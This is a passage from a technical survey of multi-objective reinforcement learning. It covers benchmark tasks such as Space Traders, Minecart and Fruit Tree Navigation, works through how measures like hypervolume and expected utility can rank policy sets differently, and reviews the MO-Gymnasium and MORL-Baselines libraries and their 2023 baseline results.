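With a constant learning rate, choosing among whole policies succeeded in only 37 of 60 runs. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the value estimates, which keep changing after each lucky or unlucky trip. Local decisions can't be the cause, because this method chooses among whole policies.

With a threshold, a small estimation error can make the agent accept a policy that the user would reject outright, whereas with a weighted sum it can only make the agent prefer a slightly worse action. DI succeeds 90% of the time, just two percentage points above the requirement. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, the estimate of its success rate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about two points, so an ordinary run of bad luck can disqualify it. Teleporting out and returning indirectly succeeds 85% of the time, but a run of good luck can make it appear to qualify,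 and it then looks better than DI because it is faster. In one run, even flying direct both ways, which has a true success rate of 81%, briefly ranked first after several unlikely successes.

A shrinking learning rate removes most of the noise in Space Traders, but it makes standard Q-learning more consistent in choosing ID. An algorithm has to solve both problems. Ding and colleagues suggest methods that adjust a policy as a whole instead of choosing each action from local values, but did not test any. They also discuss K-learning, a 2024 algorithm that finds the best policy in most runs by conditioning its values on the entire path so far. The memory needed by its table-based form grows exponentially with the number of states.

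### Resource Gathering, Fruit Tree Navigation and Minecart

Ding and colleagues think these failures went unnoticed partly because the standard benchmarks contained little randomness. Three of the four problems in the 2011 set that included Deep Sea Treasure were fully deterministic, and the fourth, Resource Gathering, had random outcomes in only one state.

Resource Gathering dates from a 2008 paper by Barrett and Narayanan and treats the risk of death as a separate objective. An agent on a small grid tries to bring home gold and a diamond. It receives three separate rewards: 1 for the gold, 1 for the diamond and −1 if it is killed. The average of the third reward is therefore minus the probability of death. According to the *Resource-Gathering* page of the Farama Foundation's MO-Gymnasium documentation, the state consists of two coordinates and two flags recording what the agent is carrying.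 That gives fewer than 150 states. The rewards are sparse, which can matter more than the size of the grid. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which learns rewards from comparisons, suggests that its learned model was imprecise in rare cases because the returns here are only 0, 1 or −1. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues used the grid to study imitation, with one expert seeking gold and the other gems. Pooling their demonstrations helped more as starting positions became more random, because the two experts then crossed the same cells more often.

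Fruit Tree Navigation has no risk or time penalty, but it has six objectives. The agent starts at the root of a binary tree and repeatedly goes left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives amounts of protein, carbohydrates, fats, vitamins, minerals and water. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses a version in which an episode lasts six moves, so there are $2^6 = 64$ leaves. The task is difficult because the range of possible preferences is so large. Shah and Jeewa could cover two objectives in Deep Sea Treasure with eleven weights spaced 0.1 apart, but the same spacing over six objectives requires 3,003 combinations. Training one agent per combination would be excessive for a problem with 64 outcomes, so the tree suits methods that share what they learn between weights. Because it has no randomness, it can't expose the failure in Space Traders.

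Minecart, a mining game that Abels and colleagues proposed, adds physical movement and long delays before rewards. A cart leaves its base, digs for two kinds of ore at any of five mines, and returns to sell them. The three objectives are the amount of each ore sold and the fuel used. The agent can accelerate, brake, turn left or right, mine, or do nothing, and it receives no reward for ore until the cart returns to base. In Abels and colleagues' experiments, the agent had to infer the cart's position and speed from two 48-by-48-pixel images.

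The weights in Minecart act as ore prices, and the best plan changes with them. The cart holds 1.5 units of ore in total. The central mine yields an average of 0.2 units of each ore per dig, so it fills the cart fastest, but half the load is wasted if only one ore is valuable. Abels and colleagues identify seven optimal policies across all weights: stay at the base, or visit one of three mines at either high or low speed. The other two mines are never worth visiting. Each dig yields a random amount of ore, but this doesn't cause the Space Traders failure because Abels and colleagues used only weighted sums. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Gymnasium Documentation* also lists a deterministic version, which lets researchers check whether random yields are the reason an algorithm performs poorly.

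### What small worlds can settle

Space Traders is a counterexample to the claim that multi-objective Q-learning always finds the best policy under SER, and readers can check this by following the calculation. Because there are only nine policies, Ding and colleagues could change one leg or one reward at a time and trace each failure to its cause. The same experiment on Minecart would not show whether the agent had misread the image, explored too little or made the kind of mistake it makes at planet B in Space Traders.

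Success on a map this small is much less informative, since MOSS chose the same policy on two maps with different correct answers. The counterexample also doesn't show how often the failure matters in practice. Vamplew and colleagues expect the necessary conditions to occur together in applications that involve risk. This is plausible, but they infer it from the structure of the problem rather than from a system in use.

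Ding and colleagues say that Space Traders is not a sufficient benchmark for future work and call for a set of larger problems, preferably in MO-Gymnasium, with varying randomness in both rewards and transitions. They also expect noisy estimates to do more damage when neural networks replace lookup tables, because the networks add approximation errors, but testing this would require a problem too large for a table.

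## Scoring a set of policies: hypervolume, expected utility and other measures

On problems larger than Space Traders, two algorithms may each return a different set of dozens of value vectors. To compare them, researchers reduce each set to one or more numbers, but common measures can rank the same two sets in opposite orders.

Suppose a front has three policies, with expected returns on two objectives of A = (1, 4), B = (3, 3) and C = (4, 1). B lies above the line from A to C, so each policy maximizes some weighted sum of the two objectives. Suppose also that one algorithm finds all three policies, another misses B, and a third misses A.

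| Policies found | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | Expected utility | Maximum utility loss | Inverted generational distance | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 11 | 191 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A, C | 7 | 187 | 3.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 18 |
| B, C | 10 | 180 | 3.17 | 1 | 0.75 | 5 |

Higher is better for hypervolume and expected utility, and lower is better for the other measures. The front is symmetrical, so an algorithm that missed C would get the same scores as the one that missed A.

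### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is the size of the region of objective space that a set of policies dominates, measured from a reference point that should be worse than all of them. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of value vectors and $\mathbf{r}$ for the reference point,

$$\text{HV}(\mathcal{F}, \mathbf{r}) = \Lambda\Big(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v} \in \mathcal{F}} [r_1, v_1] \times \cdots \times [r_d, v_d]\Big),$$

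where $\Lambda$ is area for two objectives, volume for three, and so on. From (0, 0), A covers a rectangle 1 wide and 4 high. B adds a strip 2 wide and 3 high, and C adds one more unit, for a total of 4 + 6 + 1 = 11. Without B, the total is 7, a loss of 36%.

Researchers can calculate hypervolume without knowing the true Pareto front or any user's preferences. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) also notes that a set that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume. But researchers have to choose a reference point, and their choice can determine how the sets rank.

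With the reference point at (−10, −10), losing B lowers the hypervolume only from 191 to 187, or 2%. B still adds 4 units, but A and C now add 11 each instead of 1, because their strips extend back to the reference point. The algorithm that missed A beats the one that missed B by 10 to 7 when measured from (0, 0), but loses by 180 to 187 when measured from (−10, −10). The order flips as the reference point passes (−3, −3), although neither algorithm has changed.

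The position of the reference point explains two criticisms of hypervolume that seem to conflict. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes hypervolume as biased towards the inner regions of the front, whereas Hayes and colleagues warn that adding one policy at an extreme can raise it sharply even if no user wants that policy. The bias towards inner regions occurs when the reference point is close to the front, and the sharp rise from an extreme policy occurs when it is far away.

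*A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, Alegre and colleagues, 2023) says that researchers typically use an estimate of the worst possible return as the reference point. One option is $\mathbf{r}_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the return from getting the worst reward at every step forever. If that reward is −1 on both objectives and the discount factor is 0.99, the reference point is (−100, −100). Losing B then lowers the hypervolume by 4 units out of 10,811, or less than 0.04%. A reference point that no policy can fall below may therefore make the middle of the front almost irrelevant to the score.

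### Expected utility and maximum utility loss

Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, proposed two measures based on what users would get from a set of policies. Expected utility lets each user pick the best policy in the set and averages the results over a distribution of users. With linear utility, this is

$$\text{EU}(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{v} \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}\Big].$$

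Put weight $w$ on the first objective and $1-w$ on the second. A is then worth $4-3w$, B is worth 3, and C is worth $1+3w$. A is best for weights below 1/3, C is best above 2/3, and B is best in between. If all weights are equally likely, expected utility is

$$\int_0^{1/3}(4-3w)\,dw + \int_{1/3}^{2/3}3\,dw + \int_{2/3}^{1}(1+3w)\,dw = \tfrac{7}{6} + 1 + \tfrac{7}{6} = \tfrac{10}{3}.$$

Removing B lowers expected utility to 3.25, a loss of 2.5%. This percentage depends on where zero lies. If every return were 3 points lower, expected utility would fall from 1/3 to 1/4, a loss of 25%, although the average user would lose the same 1/12 of a point.

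Maximum utility loss looks for the user who suffers most from having the learned set instead of the best available set $\mathcal{Z}$:

$$\text{MUL}(\mathcal{F}, \mathcal{Z}) = \max_{\mathbf{w}}\Big(\max_{\mathbf{v}^* \in \mathcal{Z}} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}^* - \max_{\mathbf{v} \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}\Big).$$

If B is missing, this user is the one with equal weights, who gets 2.5 from A or C instead of 3 from B, a loss of 0.5. If A is missing, the maximum loss is 1, but the user who loses that much gives no weight to the first objective and may not exist. The measure also requires the true front or a good substitute. Hayes and colleagues suggest pooling the sets found by all the compared algorithms. A loss of zero then shows only that none of the other algorithms did better.

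### What linear utility and uniform weights assume

A linear utility function lets a surplus on one objective make up for a shortfall on another at a constant rate. If the middle policy had values (2, 2) instead of (3, 3), adding it to A and C would raise the hypervolume from 7 to 8 but leave expected utility at 3.25, because A or C would always have a higher weighted sum. Hayes and colleagues therefore consider hypervolume unsuitable when utility is known to be linear, since policies that no such user would choose can increase it. But if a user judges a policy by its worst objective, (2, 2) is worth twice as much as A or C, and linear expected utility doesn't reflect this. On the original Deep Sea Treasure map, finding the eight middle treasures doesn't increase linear expected utility.

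Uniform weights assume that a user who cares about only one objective is as likely as one who wants balance. If everyone's weight on the first objective were between 0.4 and 0.6, losing B would lower expected utility from 3 to 2.65, a 12% drop instead of the 2.5% drop under uniform weights. Uniform weights also make extreme preferences rarer as the number of objectives grows. With two objectives, 40% of weightings put at least four-fifths of the weight on one objective, but with six objectives only about 0.2% do. Expected utility on a six-objective problem such as Fruit Tree Navigation therefore measures almost entirely how well the policies serve users with mixed priorities.

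Few benchmark designers argue that uniformly drawn weights describe real users' preferences. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* says no distribution is clearly suitable for toy problems, and follows "standard conventions" by drawing 100 weightings uniformly. Hayes and colleagues say expected utility is meaningful only with a good prior over utility functions.

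The maximum in the formula also assumes that users will find the best policy for themselves. With a preference-conditioned policy, however, users only enter their weights, and the network determines which policy they get. A network could learn A, B and C but give each user the policy meant for someone with the opposite weights. The formula would still give 10/3, because all three policies are in the set, but users would get an average utility of 2.

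*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoid this by scoring the policy that the network produces for each weighting, while *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) takes the maximum over the set. The backwards network could therefore have an expected utility of 2 in one paper and 3.33 in another.

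### Distances and gaps

Inverted generational distance (IGD) measures how far the points of a reference front are from the nearest policies found:

$$\text{IGD}(\mathcal{F}, \mathcal{Z}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|}\sqrt{\sum_{\mathbf{v}^* \in \mathcal{Z}} \min_{\mathbf{v} \in \mathcal{F}} \lVert \mathbf{v}^* - \mathbf{v} \rVert^2}.$$

When B is missing, it is $\sqrt{5}$ away from both A and C, so the score is $\sqrt{5}/3 \approx 0.75$. The score is the same when A is missing. If the true front is unknown, researchers usually build a reference front from the best value vectors of many runs.

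IGD can rank a dominated policy above the one that dominates it. An algorithm that finds only A scores 1.60. One that finds only (1, 3), which is no better than A on the first objective and worse on the second, scores 1.41. The dominated policy gets the better (lower) score because it is closer to B and C.

Hayes and colleagues also describe the additive ε-indicator, the smallest amount by which every return in the learned set would have to rise for the set to match or beat each point on the front. It is 2 when B is missing and 1 when A is missing. They prefer it to hypervolume because it bounds how much utility a user can lose. If utility is linear and the weights add up to one, no user loses more than ε, but the actual loss can be smaller. Without B, the worst loss is 0.5, compared with an ε of 2.

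They are more critical of the coverage ratio, which combines the share of the front that an algorithm found with the share of its policies that are on the front. It treats every missing policy as equally serious and penalises policies that are not on the front, even though these do no harm to a user who can ignore them.

Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring returns. For each objective, one sorts the values and adds up the squared differences between neighbours:

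$$\text{SP}(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}| - 1}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{F}|-1}\big(L_j(i) - L_j(i+1)\big)^2,$$

where $L_j(i)$ is the $i$-th value in the sorted list for objective $j$. With all three policies, the gaps on each objective are 1 and 2, so the sparsity is (5 + 5)/2 = 5. It rises to 18 without B, because the remaining gap on each objective is 3. Without A it stays at 5, so sparsity doesn't register the loss of an entire end of the front.

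Sparsity needs no reference point or reference front, but it rewards sets whose policies are close together. Two almost identical policies at (1, 4) and (1.1, 3.9) have a sparsity of 0.02, which counts as far better than the full front's because lower values are preferred. The formula also divides by zero when the set has only one policy. *LEMUR* (2026) therefore states that sparsity must be read alongside hypervolume, and *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also recommends using the two together.

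Researchers disagree on how to interpret and calculate sparsity. Most treat a low value as good, but Shah and Jeewa associate a high value with both gaps and more diverse solutions. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* averages the distances between neighbours without squaring them, which gives 2.24 instead of 5 for the full front.

### Whether large numbers count for more

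*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues that hypervolume is biased towards objectives with larger magnitudes. However, changing an objective's units does not change how hypervolume ranks fronts, because every area is scaled by the same factor. For example, switching the second objective from metres to centimetres multiplies its values by 100, so A becomes (1, 400), B (3, 300) and C (4, 100). The hypervolume from (0, 0) then rises from 11 to 1,100 with B and from 7 to 700 without it.

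This works only if the researcher converts the reference point to the new units too. A reference point of (0, 0) stays the same after conversion, but (−10, −10) does not. Measured from (−10, −10), the algorithm that missed A and the one that missed C originally tied at 180. If the researcher leaves the reference point there after the change, the algorithm that kept A, the best policy on the enlarged objective, scores 5,130 and the one that kept C scores 4,140. Moving the reference point to (−10, −1,000) restores the tie, at 18,000 each.

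The criticism is also justified when raw hypervolumes are averaged across tasks. Take the original and the rescaled front as two tasks, with hypervolume measured from (0, 0). An algorithm that misses B only in the second task averages (11 + 700)/2 = 355.5, and one that misses B only in the first averages (7 + 1,100)/2 = 553.5, although each missed B once. The paper's criticism was about such averages, since it compares algorithms across many variants of each problem. One algorithm's raw hypervolume ranged from 57,000 to 140,000 across three versions of a simulated running robot.

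Expected utility with fixed weights is more vulnerable to a change of units than hypervolume. Before the rescaling, the algorithm that misses A and the one that misses C both score 3.17. Afterwards, the one that misses C scores about 200.5 and the one that misses A about 151.5. A is now the best policy for 98% of weightings, and losing B lowers expected utility by less than 0.01. The paper leaves returns unnormalised when it calculates expected utility, on the grounds that a utility function should already reflect how much each objective matters. That is right for known users, whose weights would change along with the units. But uniform weights don't come from any user, so the choice of units sets the priorities. Sparsity has the same weakness, and squaring makes it worse, since multiplying an objective by 100 multiplies its contribution by 10,000.

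### Dominance or users

Felten and colleagues sort the measures into utility-based ones, which assume something about users' utility functions, and axiomatic ones, which don't but may be less informative to users. In 2015, Zintgraf and colleagues had argued that researchers should compare algorithms by the utility they offer users, and that the metrics then in use did not directly express it. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) argued for using the utility-based approach to decide which policies are worth learning.

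Hayes and colleagues extended this into a critique of hypervolume, arguing that a gain of 4 units means nothing to the person who will use the policies. They recommend measures that reflect usefulness instead. If utility is something like revenue, researchers can measure it directly. On realistic problems, nobody knows the true front, so researchers also lose hypervolume's main advantage, which is that it can be compared with a known maximum.

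*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* takes the opposite position for benchmarks, where specifying a meaningful utility function in advance is often infeasible, and relies mainly on a measure derived from hypervolume. Peter Vamplew co-wrote both this paper and the guide by Hayes and colleagues. The two positions are compatible because someone can ask a reservoir's farmers and power company about their preferences, while a simulated robot has no users to ask.

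The distinction itself is less clean than it looks, because hypervolume also averages utilities over a population of imaginary users. *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (2020) proves that, with the reference point at zero and a constant $c_d$ that depends only on the number of objectives,

$$\text{HV}(\mathcal{F}) = c_d\,\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\lambda}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{v} \in \mathcal{F}} \min_i \big(v_i/\lambda_i\big)^d\Big].$$

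With two objectives, this means drawing a ray from the reference point in a random direction $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ and measuring the distance along it to the edge of the dominated region. The hypervolume is the average squared distance multiplied by $\pi/4$. Each ray represents a user who wants the objectives in a fixed proportion and gets no benefit from a surplus of either.

These users explain much of the difference between the 36% and 2.5% losses. Without B, the user who wants equal amounts of both objectives drops from (3, 3) to (1, 1), because the extra 3 units of the second objective in A are worthless to them. Squaring the distance makes the drop look even larger. A user with linear utility and equal weights drops only from 3 to 2.5. Researchers who choose hypervolume to avoid assumptions about users therefore still make one, and they change it whenever they move the reference point.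 The guarantee about dominance still holds for any user who prefers more to less.

A weighted hypervolume makes the assumption explicit. *Preference-Shaped Expected Hypervolume and R2 Improvement* (2026), from the neighbouring field of multi-objective optimisation, includes a version that integrates a density over the dominated region, so some outcomes count more than others. If only outcomes above 2 on both objectives count, B covers one unit of area and A and C cover none, so removing B reduces the score to zero.

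All of these measures use average returns, which suits SER but not ESR. If B returned (6, 0) or (0, 6) with equal probability, no score in the table would change. The averages are also estimates, which Hayes and colleagues warn may be noisy or biased. Policies whose returns are overestimated are more likely to enter the final set, so noise tends to inflate the scores. Hayes and colleagues recommend evaluating the policies again, separately and thoroughly, before choosing one.

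### Newer measures

To make scores comparable across environments, *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* rescales each objective so that its lowest value on the optimal front becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The normalised hypervolume, $\text{HV}_{\text{norm}}$, is the hypervolume of the rescaled set measured from zero, and it can't exceed 1. Some fronts allow a higher value than others, so the normalised hypervolume generalisation ratio (NHGR) divides by the best achievable score:

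$$\text{NHGR}(\mathcal{F}, \mathcal{F}^*) = \frac{\text{HV}_{\text{norm}}(\mathcal{F})}{\text{HV}_{\text{norm}}(\mathcal{F}^*)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^*$ is the optimal front for that environment. If this front is unknown, the paper suggests pooling the best results of agents trained separately in each environment.

The ratio removes the effect of units, but it effectively moves the reference point to the worst value of each objective on the front, which is (1, 1) in the example. A becomes (0, 1), B (2/3, 2/3) and C (1, 0), so A and C no longer cover any area. The algorithm that found A and C scores 0, and one that found only B scores 1. With two objectives, the ends of the front never add anything to this score. The effect is smaller on a front with many policies, but an agent can still score 1 without learning every trade-off.

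The same paper defines the expected utility generalisation ratio as the agent's expected utility divided by that of the optimal front. The ratio is 0.975 for A and C, but it would be 0.75 if every return were 3 points lower.

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures for preference-conditioned policies. Both start by running the network on an evenly spaced grid of weights. The proportion of non-dominated solutions (PNDS) is the share of outcomes that no other outcome in the set dominates. Suppose five weightings produce A, B, C, (1, 3) and (3, 1). The last two are dominated and lie inside the region the others cover, so the hypervolume from zero is still 11, but PNDS is 3/5. Users with those two weightings get a worse policy than another the network could have given them.

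PNDS requires no reference front. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a high PNDS combined with a low hypervolume may indicate that the agent is stuck in a local optimum. A high PNDS isn't enough on its own, because a network that ignored the weights and always produced the outcome (1, 1) would have a perfect PNDS, since identical outcomes don't dominate each other.

The ordering score measures whether raising the weight on an objective increases its return. The procedure increases one weight from 0 to 1 in steps, draws the other weights at random and records the return on that objective. It then calculates Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between the recorded sequence and the same values in ascending order, converts it to $(\rho+1)/2$, and averages over objectives and repetitions.

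The backwards network from earlier has a perfect hypervolume and PNDS, but its ordering score is 0 because its return on the first objective falls from 4 to 3 to 1 as the weight on that objective rises. Responding at random would give a score of about 0.5. On one large allocation problem, the network with the highest hypervolume had an ordering score of 0.54, slightly better than random.

Because the score uses only ranks, a network whose returns were all ten times smaller could still score 1. Jiang and colleagues also found that, in complicated problems, the result can depend on how the other weights are drawn. They present the score as a supplement to hypervolume.

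### No agreed standard

Felten and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field had no consensus on which metrics to prefer in which setting, and there is little sign that one has formed since. In 2025, *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* declined to prescribe a definitive metric, arguing that no single number captures everything about a front. In 2026, *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* found limitations in all the mainstream metrics.

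Nearly all researchers report hypervolume. *PA2D-MORL* and *LEMUR* add sparsity, *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* adds expected utility, and *BEAVER* (2025), a newer benchmark, includes all three. But expected utility and sparsity each have at least two formulas, and researchers often share reference points for hypervolume informally. Shah and Jeewa, for example, took theirs from a discussion on the GitHub page of MORL-Baselines, a public library of algorithms.

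Publishing the value vectors themselves would avoid much of the difficulty, because readers could apply whichever reference point, weights or formula suits their purpose. Felten and colleagues did this for their comparison of algorithms, storing the approximate fronts online along with the scores.

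## MO-Gymnasium and its baseline results

Researchers can't use published value vectors to compare two algorithms if the algorithms were run on different versions of a task. Before 2023, MORL researchers often had no easy way to rule this out. Felten and colleagues found many benchmark problems in the literature but no widely used library that collected them. The closest was MORL-Glue, a 2017 collection written in Java for algorithms that use lookup tables, but most researchers had moved to Python and neural networks. Some groups released their code and then stopped maintaining it. Researchers who wanted to test a new algorithm against an old one might have to rebuild both the old algorithm and the task, and small differences in either could change the result.

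Felten and colleagues responded with a library of tasks (MO-Gymnasium), a library of algorithms (MORL-Baselines) and a public collection of results from running the algorithms on the tasks.

### A shared interface

MO-Gymnasium copies the interface of Gymnasium (formerly OpenAI Gym), the standard library for single-objective reinforcement learning. An algorithm sends an action to the environment and gets back a new observation, a reward vector instead of Gymnasium's single number, and a signal indicating whether the episode has ended.

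In the mining game Minecart, for example, suppose the cart returns to base with 1 unit of the first ore and 0.5 units of the second. Simply existing for a step costs 0.005 units of fuel, so the environment returns (1, 0.5, −0.005). A wrapper, which is a layer of code around a task that changes one of its properties, can turn this vector back into a single reward. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, gives an example in which the LinearReward wrapper applies weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2:

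$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (-0.005) = 0.899$$

These weights add up to 1.2 instead of 1, but dividing them all by 1.2 would not change which policy is best. This one line of code merges the objectives, so any single-objective algorithm that works with Gymnasium can train on the task. However, the user has to choose the weights before training.

Every task name ends in a version number, as in "minecart-v0", and the maintainers raise the number whenever they change a task in a way that could affect performance. The two layouts of Deep Sea Treasure also have separate names, which removes much of the earlier confusion about which map a paper used. A function returns a task's exact Pareto front if it is known.

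A task's version number covers its rules but not all the code around it. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2024), version 1.0.1 of the library corrected the front it calculates for deterministic Minecart, and version 1.2.0 fixed an off-by-one error in discounted episode returns. Neither fix changed how the cart moves, but either could change a reported score, so researchers need to state both the library version and the task version.

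### Do the objectives describe a real choice?

The library had more than 20 environments in 2023. The table gives examples of each kind.

| Kind of task | Example | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Breakable Bottles | Time, bottles delivered, bottles dropped |
| Classic control | Lunar Lander | Landing or crashing, a guidance reward, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel |
| Video game | Super Mario | Distance, time, deaths, coins, enemies killed |
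| Driving | Highway | Speed, keeping to the right lane, crashes |
| Water management | Water Reservoir | Upstream flooding, water shortage, and optionally power shortage and downstream flooding |
| Simulated robot | Hopper | Speed, jumping height, energy |

Many of these began as single-objective tasks whose rewards researchers later split into parts, in some cases years before the library existed. The clearest case is MO-HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six motorised joints. In the original Gymnasium task, the reward at each step is the robot's forward speed, times a fixed weight, minus a control cost. MO-HalfCheetah returns the two parts separately:

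$$r_1 = \text{forward speed}, \qquad r_2 = -\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert^2 = -(a_1^2 + \cdots + a_6^2)$$

Each $a_i$ is the torque command for one joint, between −1 and 1.

Suppose the robot can sprint at speed 10 with a control cost of 4, or trot at speed 6 with a cost of 1. If the designer subtracts $c$ times the cost from the speed, sprinting scores $10 - 4c$ and trotting scores $6 - c$. Sprinting scores higher whenever $c$ is below 4/3, so a conventional agent trained with such a $c$ would learn only to sprint. A multi-objective agent can learn both and leave the choice to whoever operates the robot.

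The split makes sense because someone operating a battery-powered robot might well face this choice. But the second reward only roughly approximates battery use, because mechanical power also depends on how fast each joint turns. The task also has no battery that runs out and no deadline to determine how much speed is worth.

Other splits are harder to connect to a user. The guidance reward in Lunar Lander is a hint that helps the agent learn to land, and nobody would accept more crashes to get more of it. If the main and side engines drew on the same tank, an operator would just add up the fuel. In the two-objective Ant task, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) define it in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a four-legged robot gets one reward for its speed along the x-axis and another for its speed along the y-axis. If it can run equally fast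 in every direction, the best angle $\theta$ from the x-axis for weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ satisfies

$$\tan\theta = w_2/w_1.$$

The weights then control the agent's behaviour. This is a reasonable test of whether an algorithm can produce many different behaviours, but it has little bearing on cases where people disagree over what a system should do. Highway and Water Reservoir are closer to those cases, because speed competes with safety in the first and flood protection competes with water supply in the second.

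### What the algorithms assume

MORL-Baselines contained the following algorithms in 2023.

| Algorithm | How it works | Utility | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO Q-learning | Keeps a table of values for each objective and picks actions by their combined score | Linear | One policy; discrete states and actions |
| Multi-policy MO Q-learning | Repeats MO Q-learning with different weights | Linear | Discrete states and actions |
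| Optimistic linear support (OLS) | Chooses which weights to train on next | Linear | Needs another algorithm to do the training |
| Pareto Q-learning | Stores a set of non-dominated value vectors for each action | Non-linear, SER | Discrete states and actions; deterministic environments |
| EUPG | Adjusts a policy using both past rewards and expected future ones | Non-linear, ESR | One policy; discrete states and actions |
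| Envelope | Trains one network that takes the weights as an input | Linear | Discrete actions |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) | Learns from past episodes which actions produce a requested return | Non-linear, ESR or SER | Discrete actions; deterministic environments |
| PGMORL | Evolves a population of policies and predicts which ones are most worth training further | Linear | Continuous actions; two objectives |
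| CAPQL | Feeds the weights to both the policy network and the network that estimates values | Linear | Continuous actions |
| GPI-LS and GPI-PD | Combine policies already learned and choose the most useful weights to train on next; GPI-PD also learns a model of the environment | Linear | None on the type of action |

The algorithms in seven of the ten rows assume linear utility (a weighted sum of the objectives). Of the other three, Pareto Q-learning and PCN are for deterministic environments, and EUPG learns only one policy, for a utility function the user supplies in advance. None of the three handles continuous actions.

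This left two large gaps. The library had no algorithm designed to find a set of policies for users with non-linear utility functions in an environment with randomness, such as Space Traders. It also had none designed for a simulated robot like HalfCheetah when the user judges it by its worst objective. Better software alone would not have closed the first gap, because it reflects the unsolved problems that Ding and colleagues found on a map with only two states.

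### The 2023 experiments

Felten and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times on each environment it supported, using computing clusters in Luxembourg and Brussels. All the runs together took about three months of computation.

On the convex version of Deep Sea Treasure, Pareto Q-learning and a table-based version of GPI-LS both found essentially the whole Pareto front. On the concave version, Pareto Q-learning found the front again, but the algorithms that rely on weighted sums stopped improving without reaching the middle treasures, as expected from the shape of that map's front. Pareto Q-learning also recovered the front of Fruit Tree Navigation. All three tasks are deterministic, which suits Pareto Q-learning.

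On Minecart, GPI-PD learned the most from a given number of steps and finished ahead of PCN, Envelope and GPI-LS on every measure Felten and colleagues plotted. PCN beat Envelope even though Minecart's ore yields are random and PCN is meant for environments without randomness. When they plotted the same results against training time, PCN was indistinguishable from the GPI methods because its implementation runs quickly. Which algorithm looks best on Minecart therefore depends on whether data or computing time is scarce. A team training on a physical machine would care more about data, while a team with a fast simulator might care more about time.

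On HalfCheetah, GPI-LS and GPI-PD did better on hypervolume and expected utility, but PGMORL and CAPQL had better sparsity because their policies lay closer together along the front. A user would probably prefer GPI-LS or GPI-PD, since closely spaced policies can score well on sparsity even when they perform poorly.

Felten and colleagues reported results by training time for two-objective Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot. PGMORL looked better by training time than by number of steps, but both GPI methods still outperformed it. The differences between CAPQL, GPI-LS and GPI-PD were no longer clear when Hopper had a third objective, and they were also unclear on a version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions.

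### Why these results are not a league table

Training budgets differed widely for the HalfCheetah fronts that Felten and colleagues plotted. PGMORL had 5 million steps, CAPQL and GPI-LS had 200,000 each, and GPI-PD had 100,000. Felten and colleagues explain that some algorithms run fast but need more data, so equal step counts would also have been unfair in a way. The gap makes the GPI methods' success on HalfCheetah more impressive. It also weakens any conclusion from PGMORL's denser front, since the extra training may have produced some of the additional policies.

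The algorithms also build on different single-objective algorithms. PGMORL uses PPO, which dates from 2017, while the algorithms it is compared with use newer ones. Felten and colleagues think this had a large effect on the results and expect that PGMORL would improve if rebuilt on a newer algorithm. They suspect that Envelope's results also suffer because it overestimates values, as does the single-objective algorithm it extends. So a weak score for PGMORL or Envelope doesn't show that evolving a population, or feeding weights to a network, is a bad way to handle several objectives.

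The researchers also did not tune the settings exhaustively. They mostly kept those from the original papers and made small adjustments when results were unsatisfactory. Four of the seven people who wrote the toolkit paper had also created GPI-LS and GPI-PD, so they presumably knew how to get those algorithms working well. An independent comparison would be more convincing, although this overlap is not a sign of bias.

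The paper's main text says that GPI-PD "significantly outperforms" the other algorithms on Minecart. Its appendix, which is the better guide, warns against treating any of the results as evidence of performance differences, because there were too few runs and too little tuning. The experiments do show that the implementations learn, and that they fail where theory predicts, as the weighted-sum methods do on the concave map. The online records also include every run's settings and exact code version, so other researchers can repeat a run or add a new algorithm without retraining the old ones.

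### C-MORL's higher scores

Many newer algorithms use these libraries for their comparisons. One is C-MORL, which Liu and colleagues designed to fill gaps in the front. It first trains a few policies, typically six, with different fixed weights. It then selects the policies with the widest gaps around them and tries to improve each on one objective at a time, while keeping every other return above 90% of its value at the previous update. For positive returns, this limit changes with each update, so the policy can move along the front instead of staying near its starting point. An objective could in principle lose more than half its value after seven updates ($0.9^7 \approx 0.48$). After training, a user enters weights and receives the best stored policy for them, so the balance can change without retraining.

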